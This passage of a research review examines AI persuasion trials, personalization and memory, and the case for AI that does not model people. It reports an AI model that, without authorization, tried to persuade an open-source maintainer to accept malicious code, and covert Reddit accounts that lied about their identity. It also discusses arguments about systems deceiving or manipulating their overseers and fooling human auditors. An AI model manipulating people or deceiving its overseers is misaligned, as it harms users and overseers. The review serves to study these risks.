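A higher share of thumbs-up would matter most if a company trained directly on those clicks. Many companies instead train a preference model, which learns from human judgments to score answers, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite answers that undermine a person's own judgment, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked without it. The preference model therefore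 did little to reduce harmful answers, though it did not favor them as users apparently did.

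## Do the effects last, and do they reach values as well as opinions?

In most persuasion trials, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot, then ask for their opinion again a few minutes later. These trials can't show whether the new opinion lasts, or whether people would have had the conversation without being paid. In 2026, three political scientists built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for whatever they liked, and had it covertly argue with some of them for eight weeks.

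### A covert persuader in everyday use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The chatbot ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it before the experiment began.

The researchers then gave 1,422 of them a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, but at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. Everyone else kept the ordinary version. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers also randomly chose 632 of them to have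 a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey at the end.

The covert chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, about a tenth as much as the open conversation, which moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a vote on a ballot proposal. By that measure, the covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero, because the 0.034 is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had registered in advance, and the 1-point gain could easily be chance.

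The covert chatbot had a user model. The researchers asked people who already used another assistant to bring a document from it describing their preferences, and this document went into the chatbot's prompt. This happened in every group, so the trial tests whether a familiar, personalized assistant can persuade people covertly, but not whether the personalization helps. The hidden instruction depended only on which side of the issue the person was on.

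### Why so little got through

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, or about twice per person in eight weeks. They had picked basic income because it fits easily into talk about money and work. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

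Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap between the two effects. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had worked as well as the open conversation, the average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average was 0.034, which works out to about 0.07 for each person who heard the argument. So limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and the remaining factor of about five arose because the argument had changed the people who heard it so little by the final survey.

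One reason is that the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effects had also had more time to fade, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old. When a conversation had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for openings within the week before the survey. This comparison is only suggestive, because what people chose to talk about determined which group they were in. Still, the tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference between covert and open persuasion.

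People's chat histories helped to predict whether they would encounter the argument. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction and counted how often the subject would have come up. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the lowest. However, their views changed no more than those of the lowest third. A company could use such histories to find people it can reach, but on this evidence they would not be any easier to persuade.

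An operator could make the chatbot raise the subject more often, but people noticed even this restrained version. They rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the trial, though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

### Has AI persuasion shown up in the world?

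The covert trial supports a wider argument that laboratory results overstate what AI persuasion can do. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for its effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races. Some campaigns had chatbots text voters. In one, 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

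If a campaign sent such messages to 100,000 voters, at those rates 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour. Even if the chatbot moved the votes of those who stayed by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation did with support for basic income, the campaign would gain only 36 to 71 votes.

Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments, unlike people in ordinary life, have already agreed to pay attention. Simon makes the same point and adds that changing an existing view is harder still. Simon also cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest even though AI makes the conversation itself very cheap, which suggests that reaching voters accounts for much of the cost.

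Some of Tadepalli's evidence is weak. Advertisements are not conversations, so we can't infer much from their failure about what chatbots can do, and a polling error can have many causes. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, none of which gained a real audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and the most effective ones may be the hardest to detect.

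In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) likewise gives more weight to real-world effects than to experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between an average person's and an average professional's. But Linch also describes a case where AI seems to have done better in the real world than in testing. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th when OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments on similar topics. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counselor. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the 98th-percentile figure is hard to check. The obstacle that Tadepalli and Simon describe is also absent on the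 forum, because its members ask for counterarguments.

Defenders of the laboratory results can reply that small shifts matter if they affect enough people. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect the size of theirs could matter in a close election. If ten million voters used a covertly persuasive chatbot, a 1-point shift would change 100,000 votes. Their trial doesn't show that this would happen, because the confidence interval for that item runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Such a shift would also be hard to recognize in an election result.

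The shortage of openings also matters less for subjects that people bring up themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. By contrast, Ruth asks about the job in the other city herself, so nobody has to steer her towards it. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and co-authors in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. An operator who wanted to influence decisions like these would have far more opportunities than the covert chatbot had.

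Some persuasion doesn't need a large audience. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Without authorization, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Election results and opinion surveys would not detect an attempt to influence one well-placed person.

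### How quickly persuasion fades

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the trial but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they never measured how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

They do have follow-up data from an earlier test. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version improved people's opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original effect. Other effects seem to fade more slowly. Linch cites a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

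How quickly effects fade determines whether years of use would produce much larger ones. Suppose a chatbot makes its case every three weeks, each mention shifts a person's view by s, and 60% of any shift survives until the next mention. The total then approaches

s × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = s / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5s.

Under these assumptions, a lifetime of covert argument would have only two and a half times the effect of a single mention. If nothing faded, the total would pass 17s within a year and keep growing. The actual total may be somewhere in between, with part of each shift fading quickly and the rest persisting. Weekly surveys during the covert trial found no sign of a growing effect, but with only about two mentions per person in eight weeks, very little could have accumulated.

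### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Velez and colleagues gave every group the same personalization, while Akbulut and colleagues varied it in their five-day trial of relationship advice, comparing chatbots given a survey-based profile, summaries of earlier sessions, or no personal information.

Most of the changes came from repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more competent and useful. Average closeness on a seven-point scale was 4.22 with the survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalization.

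After the first session, willingness to act on the chatbot's advice was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the memory group than in the group without personalization, and 0.41 lower in the survey group. A user model can't explain the difference in the memory group, because that chatbot had nothing to remember yet and differed from the unpersonalized one only in its instructions to tailor its answers. Those instructions may also explain some of the difference in the survey group. Over the next four days, the survey group closed about half of the gap.

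An exploratory test gave a result in the opposite direction. At the end of the trial, people listed possible uses for a paperclip to earn a bonus, and could take suggestions from an assistant. On average, the memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the unpersonalized group (0.17 standard deviations), but no more of the impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct this result for the number of tests they ran, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that the memory group was slightly more open to the chatbot's ideas but did not trust it blindly.

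Memory may also lead people to reveal more. People in every group shared more personal details in their messages as the days passed, but the increase was faster in the memory group, even though people in that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. This result is also exploratory, but it raises the possibility that an assistant with memory gradually builds a more detailed user model without its users noticing how much they have told it.

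Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors also tested memory in a 2025 longitudinal trial. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier chats did not make it more likeable or affect people's social and emotional health. But it did make people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think of AI as conscious.

### What has anyone measured about values?

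A value is something a person cares about across many choices, and none of these outcomes fits that definition. Support for basic income is an opinion about one policy, and closeness to a chatbot is a feeling about one product. Norms about what is acceptable are closer to values. After five days, participants in the relationship trial found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from AI and to tell it intimate things. But all of them had used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show that this caused the change. Personalization did not strengthen the trend, and both personalized groups ended up less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the unpersonalized group.

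Akbulut and colleagues could have measured changes in values directly by repeating two standard questionnaires after the trial, but they did not. Everyone had completed these beforehand, answering questions about what they considered right and what principles guided their lives. Software included the answers in the survey group's profiles.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that measured people's values after a conversation with AI. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire each time. Before advising on the second dilemma, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text based on the same models' ideas. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

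People who talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, so the cause was probably a tendency the models share rather than anything they inferred about individuals.

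Since the shift did not carry over to the next dilemma, the conversations probably changed which values people had in mind rather than what they cared about in general. But a temporary shift can still have permanent results. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who has a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who would rather stay. An assistant that dwelt on this person's career could affect the decision without recommending anything, and the effect would only have to last until the person answered the offer.

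Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a change that lasted longer. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only about half of the participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

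Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes after the conversation were not statistically significant. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which could be mistaken for an effect of this chatbot because it always pushed towards the middle. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

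It is less clear whether the participants' values changed. A change in someone's values should also affect their judgment of cases the chatbot never mentioned, but the participants later rated the same acts they had discussed. They may have remembered an argument about a particular case without changing any general principle. The conversations also had only limited and inconsistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish those acts.

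Research without AI suggests that values can be changed deliberately. Rahman and colleagues cite a review that found small to medium effects across 25 experiments targeting people's values directly, for example by asking people to analyze their reasons for holding them. They also mention a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot could lead someone through similar exercises over many sessions, choosing each one based on what it had learned about the person. None of the trials in this report tested this.

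Linch (2026) warns in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that much more persuasive systems could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. A person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, but the longest of these trials covered 12 weeks of use and measured opinions rather than values. An assistant might treat ambition as the measure of a good life through eight months of conversation. The closest experiment to this tested a chat of up to ten minutes about someone else's dilemma.

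## What is the case for building AI that does not model people?

The persuasion trials tested how chatbots affected people's opinions over minutes or weeks. The proposal to build AI that doesn't model people predates those chatbots, and the researchers behind it had far more capable systems in mind. They feared that such a system could outwit its supervisors, and some also feared that it could cause something worse than human extinction.

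### The behaviorist genie

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, a website that explained concepts in mathematics and AI safety. This AI would understand objects and technology but be allowed to model minds only with an approved class of simple models. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behavior without describing what went on in people's minds. A behaviorist genie might predict that Ruth will open the door when the bell rings, but it would not represent whom she hopes to see.

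Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would reduce four dangers:

- The genie might deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- A very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so the genie could harm someone just by running the model. Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime".
- The genie might understand its own mind well enough to keep making itself more intelligent.
- It might model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which could give them a way to influence it.

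Mindcrime could occur during an ordinary task. As Arbital points out, even reading the instructions for a toaster oven can involve working out what their writer meant.

Yudkowsky thought this genie could still do things important enough to change the world's prospects, which is rare among designs that make an AI safer by restricting it. But most of the work of making it safe would remain, including getting it to accept correction. Teaching it what people want would also be harder, because it couldn't model them.

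Enforcing the restriction would also be difficult. Software would have to detect every attempt to model a person, even indirectly through things that human choices affect, such as traffic or the price of steel. The genie would also have to keep the restriction whenever it modified itself. Yudkowsky considered a simpler design that can't improve itself and whose human supervisors approve each new subject it models. But if it asked to model some new aspect of people once per second, they would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

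In a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Paul Christiano, who later worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI, said it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction on modeling people would make the problem much easier. He argued that if a system behaves well only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

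### Auditing a system that knows its auditors

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant developed the case further in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. Planners first test it on invented cities and inspect the results. The planners want a good design, but can only check whether a design looks good to them. A system that models the planners can exploit this by producing designs that look better to them than they are.

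Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 designs, 300 of them good, and the planners approve 270 of the good ones from each. The first system has information only about transport, and the planners mistakenly approve 10% of its bad designs, or 70, so 79% of the approved designs are good. The second has learned what planners like, and they mistakenly approve 80% of its bad designs, or 560, so only 33% of the approved designs are good. The planners were equally careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design from the second system is good.

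Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem completely. If engineers discard or repair every version whose flaws they notice, they favor versions with flaws they don't notice. This selection is an outer loop like the one that revealed hidden incentives in the simulated news feed. Kumar and Garrabrant think the selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people audit a version, while a system with a human model can optimize for approval all the time.

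### Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement

In 2021, Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Garrabrant claimed that an AI might do advanced science without modeling people, that such an AI might be safer, and that it might be enough to secure a good future. He thought the last claim was unlikely to be true, but likely enough to deserve research.

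His argument for safety was that modeling people is "close" to manipulating them. He mainly meant that someone inspecting the system from the inside would struggle to tell the two apart, not that a system doing one might suddenly start doing the other. He thought researchers might learn, with 20 years of effort, to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he had no hope that they could distinguish a highly intelligent system trying to manipulate its overseers from one honestly trying to help them. He therefore thought it would be safer to forbid all thinking about people than to allow some and look for bad intentions.

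Garrabrant compared the check he wanted to a method for removing racial bias from credit scores. Engineers test whether they can read an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring program, then train the program until they can't. He wanted a much better version of this for information about people in general, and said nobody yet had the right mathematical concept for it.

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, even if they give it feedback, while one that does marketing needs to know a lot.

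Garrabrant replied that a system learns about people from oversight itself. If engineers reward a bridge design only for standing up in a simulation, the reward contains little information about the engineers. If they also judge the reasoning behind the design, their standards and blind spots affect the reward, and the system can learn them. Shah accepted this and said he had started the conversation with a stronger claim. Using made-up numbers, he suggested that judging the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a marketing system.

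Shah concluded from this that avoiding human models would mean giving up a safeguard that could greatly improve safety. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system might reach right answers by methods nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this danger was real and did not claim it was smaller than the danger of manipulation. He argued that the two dangers differ in kind, so researchers should try to reduce both.

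Shah also thought the protection would weaken as systems became more capable. A system that knows nothing about people can't plan how to deceive them successfully. But a system with its own goals may seek more resources, many of which people control. If it is intelligent enough, it could quickly learn about people and then deceive them. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want to rely forever on systems that don't model people. They would give people more time, but people would eventually have to bring human values into the system anyway.

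The main argument for working on the idea was that it was neglected. Garrabrant observed that the leading approaches to AI safety all involved people heavily, by having an AI learn either what people want or how they break problems into parts. Shah didn't dispute this, but he thought a plan based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant didn't expect any existing plan to work, so he placed more value on trying different ones. Much of their disagreement came from how optimistic each was about AI safety in general.

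Another problem was that AI without human models might not be useful, and Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this. They could not say how an AI that proves theorems would lead to a better future for people. Even puzzles contain traces of whoever designed them, and a transit system exists to serve passengers. Shah doubted that systems without human models could compete with those that have them. He did support steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, which doesn't require building an AI that knows nothing about people.

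### Outcomes worse than extinction

The worst-case argument for avoiding human models is that an AI that represents what people value could end up pursuing the opposite. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If developers gave an AI a complete and correct formula, V, for everything people value, maximizing V would produce the best possible future, but a single misplaced minus sign could make the AI maximize −V and produce the worst.

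An invented example shows how much depends on the detail in the formula:

| Outcome | Score with full human values | Score with a single "bad" label |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish | +100 | +1 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | −1 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −10,000 | −1 |

Both systems give flourishing the highest score when they work properly. If an error reverses the sign of the scores, the system with full human values gets its highest score, +10,000, from torment. The other system gets +1 from either death or torment, so it has no reason to prefer torment. The result would still be a catastrophe, but probably not the worst one, because torment requires keeping people alive in very particular conditions.

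A sign error of this kind has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the reward while a language model was learning from human ratings. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty in the training objective, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. If the raters had given all unacceptable text the same low score, the reversed reward would not have favored sexually explicit text over other unacceptable text.

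Conflict can also lead to the worst outcomes. If an AI acts on V, a hostile party can work out which outcome the AI would give up most to avoid, then threaten to cause it. Tobias Baumann discusses such threats in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, which is about preventing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He wants AI systems that don't make threats or give others a reason to make them. He doesn't think aligning AI with human values is enough, since an AI under human control could still be drawn into a conflict that causes vast suffering.

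Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the AI's goals, so that it would treat something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a certain string of characters on it, as the worst thing possible. If a sign error made the AI pursue what it was meant to avoid, it would fill the universe with these sheets, and anyone threatening the AI would threaten to print more of them. But the AI could work out that nobody would make the sheets if its goals didn't rank them so low. It would then have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

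He preferred that an early AI have no complete representation of human values, particularly of the things people consider worse than death. It could instead avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. He also suggested that people labeling examples for an AI could use one "bad" label for death and everything worse, as in the table, but warned that a system might still recover the finer distinctions.

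Yudkowsky doesn't apply this reasoning to ordinary extinction, because he thinks an AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34. Developers can therefore only try to prevent the errors. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, so he thinks developers can stay far away from them.

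Readers of the Arbital page raised two objections. One was that an AI that doesn't distinguish death from worse fates won't pick the lesser evil when it has to choose between them. The other was that a system can hardly learn what people value without learning what they want to avoid. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

The argument also covers only some of the ways AI could cause enormous suffering. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, separates harm that intelligent beings cause on purpose from harm that is a side effect of other goals, such as running detailed simulations of evolution that contain suffering creatures. An AI that knew nothing about people could cause the second kind without knowing it. Keeping a powerful AI ignorant of people would also offer limited protection against a cruel ruler who controlled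 it, since making people suffer doesn't take much knowledge of psychology. DiGiovanni considers the worst of these outcomes much less likely than extinction, so the case for preventing them depends on how bad they would be.

### Manipulation and the worst outcomes need different safeguards

To manipulate people, a system only has to find out what changes their behavior. The recommender in the simulated news feed shifted readers' interests without representing suffering, so reversing a sign could not have made it seek suffering. Removing a system's detailed knowledge of what people fear might therefore fail to stop manipulation but still make the worst outcomes less likely. The single "bad" label might also fail to stop manipulation, because it affects how the system ranks outcomes but not what it knows about persuasion.

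Deleting Ruth's profile might remove some of what her assistant could use to influence her while leaving its knowledge of what hurts people in general, which is the knowledge that matters in the worst case.

The protection against error may also last longer than the protection against conflict. Shah's highly capable science system could learn about people in pursuit of resources, which would let it manipulate them. Its goals might still contain nothing about human suffering, so a sign error in them would not make torment its goal. But its new knowledge could make it better at threatening people, which would weaken the protection against conflict.

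### Do the premises fit today's language models?

Garrabrant's argument is about a system that never learned much about people, but language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about what people want, believe and fear. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text and video to be more likely to produce models of people than training in a virtual world. They also argued that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and decide early. Developers of a general assistant largely make that decision when they choose its training text, unless they can filter the text or remove the knowledge afterwards.

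The premise about inspection also fits language models poorly. Garrabrant wanted an alarm that would go off whenever a system modeled people. In an assistant like Ruth's, that would happen in nearly every conversation, because answering her well involves representing what she wants. Her assistant's overseers would have to distinguish helpful from manipulative uses of that information, which is the task Garrabrant considered hopeless. If he was right, his argument is a reason to worry about language models, but it doesn't offer a way to make them safer.

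Shah's point about oversight is stronger for a model that has already read so much about people. Feedback on its reasoning adds little to its general knowledge of them, so withholding that feedback would lose the safeguard for little benefit. Feedback can still teach a model about its particular raters, as the experiments with gameable users showed, and it can reward the model for using what it knows. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about whose approval they reward, even when a model already understands people.

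The claim that useful work needs human models is true of advice, teaching and care, but less clearly true of science. Shah himself mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work without such models. Todd suggests in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that developers may be able to build narrower tools for medical research that don't carry the risk of losing control. Such tools could be used to study proteins with little information about minds. A tool for developing depression treatments would need more, because doctors assess depression partly by asking patients how they feel.

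Christiano's prediction about usefulness has held up well so far. Companies have built general assistants on human text and then added memories of individual users. Building AI that does not model people may still be neglected, as Garrabrant said, but partly because customers want the abilities it would remove. Baumann likewise expects worst-case safety to remain neglected, because companies profit from AI that reliably does what they want but have little to gain commercially from precautions against astronomical suffering.

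The worst-case argument depends less on what information a language model contains than on what its training rewards. A model can contain a description of torture without having any tendency to bring it about. The preference models that score answers during training are more worrying, because they have to rank good answers above harmful ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that preference models trained on 1,000 harmful pairs of medical or financial answers came to favor harmful answers to general questions as well. Models trained on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs changed much less.

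The experiment involved choices between written answers, which are far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a preference for harm learned in one field can spread to others. A preference model that couldn't recognize harm wouldn't fail in this way, but it also couldn't be used to train a language model to avoid harm. Using one score for everything unacceptable might be a workable compromise, though developers could no longer train a model to choose a minor harm over a serious one.

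Some researchers who work on the worst cases now focus on how language models tend to behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers traits that could make astronomical suffering more likely, including spitefulness, sadism and a tendency to punish. It describes a shift from measuring these traits to understanding and steering how they emerge. The Center expects that preventing personas with such traits would probably reduce the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. This approach doesn't require a model to be ignorant of what people fear, but it doesn't protect against someone deliberately training a model to be cruel.

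## Does removing the user model reduce manipulation?

Suppressing human modeling means keeping an AI system from having or using models of people. Developers can withhold profiles and memories from the system, erase what it has inferred about its user, filter human psychology out of its training text, or confine it to subjects that don't involve people. Ruth can turn off her profile and memories herself in her assistant's settings, but confining the assistant to subjects that don't involve people would rule out most of what she uses it for.

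### Withholding profiles and memory

If Ruth switches off her assistant's memory, the software stops adding her profile and past conversations to the prompt, but the model keeps its general ability to model people.

The persuasion trials allow a rough estimate of how much influence this removes. Suppose a generic message moves people by b points on average and a profile adds p points. With the profile, the message moves them by b + p, so removing the profile removes this share of the effect:

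p / (b + p)

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and personal information added an average of 0.43. Personal information therefore accounted for about 5% of the combined effect (0.43 / 8.77), or between 3% and 7% given the confidence interval for the 0.43 estimate. Deleting a profile would halve the effect only if the profile added as much as the generic message does, about 19 times what it added in these experiments.

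The same formula gives very different answers for other trials:

| Trial | Effect without the information (b) | Added by the information (p) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, average | 8.34 points | 0.43 points | 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, upper limit for any one method | 8.34 points | 1 point | 11% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 6.2 points | −1.4 points | −29% |
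| Wei and colleagues | 26% of conversations | 27 percentage points | 51% |

The negative share means that deleting the profile would have made the messages 29% more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. The last row counts the conversations in which people moved towards the chatbot's position. Wei and colleagues gave that chatbot data on heart rate and pupil size. Their experiment was small, and removing these signals also meant removing the chatbot's instructions to adapt. The 5% estimate is by far the most precise, but it applies to profiles of about a dozen facts or fewer.

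An operator could probably make up a 5% loss fairly easily. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims caused the increase, adding one or two more would make up for losing the profile.

False information may weaken persuasion more than missing information. Caffier and colleagues found in both their experiments that charity appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. They suggest that an appeal plainly meant for someone else seems less relevant than a neutral one. A privacy tool might therefore protect Ruth better by filling her profile with invented details than by deleting it, but the invented details would also spoil the honest advice she wants.

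### What a model can infer again

Without a file on Ruth, the assistant can start building a new user model from her first message. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five models on conversations that never stated the user's race, gender or age but contained hints, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed all five models' film recommendations. Hints that the user was White did not significantly change any model's recommendations, perhaps because the models already treat such a user as the default.

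Deleting the memory file may not hide a user's identity from an assistant that works on their computer. Zhong and colleagues point out that a coding agent may find its user's name in personal files or in the settings of the software that tracks changes to code. Models can also recognize some authors by their writing style.

But a model needs time to infer what a user is like, as Williams and colleagues found when their model had only one message to work from. Withholding a profile should therefore protect people better in brief exchanges than in long ones.

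A longer conversation may still not reveal everything that a profile would. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) has language models try to persuade simulated clients over six turns, and another model scores the results. Personalization scores stopped rising before persuasion scores did, which suggests that the persuaders soon ran out of ways to adapt to the client. Models that received the client's full profile were significantly more persuasive. Because the clients were simulated and a model did the scoring, these results are much weaker evidence than the trials with real people.

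Withholding stored data also prevents some uses of a user model that come before any conversation. Without records to search, an operator can't pick out people who are likely to raise a useful subject, as the researchers who ran the covert chatbot trial could.

This protection would be inconvenient for Ruth, who would have to explain her father's illness again each time it mattered. If she forgot, the assistant might miss its relevance. There may also be a less obvious drawback. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues asked people before and after how comfortable they were seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. Comfort fell among people whose chatbot had no personal information and among those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Among people whose chatbot had a survey-based profile, it didn't fall for friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues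 suggest that a chatbot drawing on survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. If that is right, removing this kind of profile could slightly increase people's dependence on the assistant.

### The right to a feed without profiling

European law already lets people withhold their user models from some recommenders. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behavior. A feed of the newest posts from accounts a user follows would normally qualify as a version without profiling.

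That feed would still depend on the accounts she follows, including any she began to follow because of the algorithm. A platform could also satisfy Article 38 with a feed that showed everyone the same popular, angry posts. The field experiments found effects on attitudes when researchers changed the ranking rule, and none when Kalra replaced only the user model. The right therefore removes the user model, which has less evidence against it than the ranking rule, although other articles of the Act require these platforms to assess and reduce wider risks from how they rank content.

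Many people may not use the European option if they have to look for it, since most participants in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed even though they could choose the chronological one. Platforms have little reason to advertise the option, because users in Kalra's study spent much less time on the platform after losing their own vectors. None of the field experiments tested the European option, though the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram were similar to it.

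### Erasing attributes inside the model

Even without a file on Ruth, an assistant may infer from her questions that she is a woman of about 40. Concept erasure is meant to remove such an inference from the model's activations.

The simplest method looks for a direction in the activations that tracks the attribute, then removes the part of each activation vector that lies along it. If h is the vector and v is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

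h′ = h − α(v · h)v,

where v · h is the sum of the products of matching entries and α sets the strength of the edit. Take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With α = 1, the edited vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with v is 0, so a probe that reads along v finds nothing.

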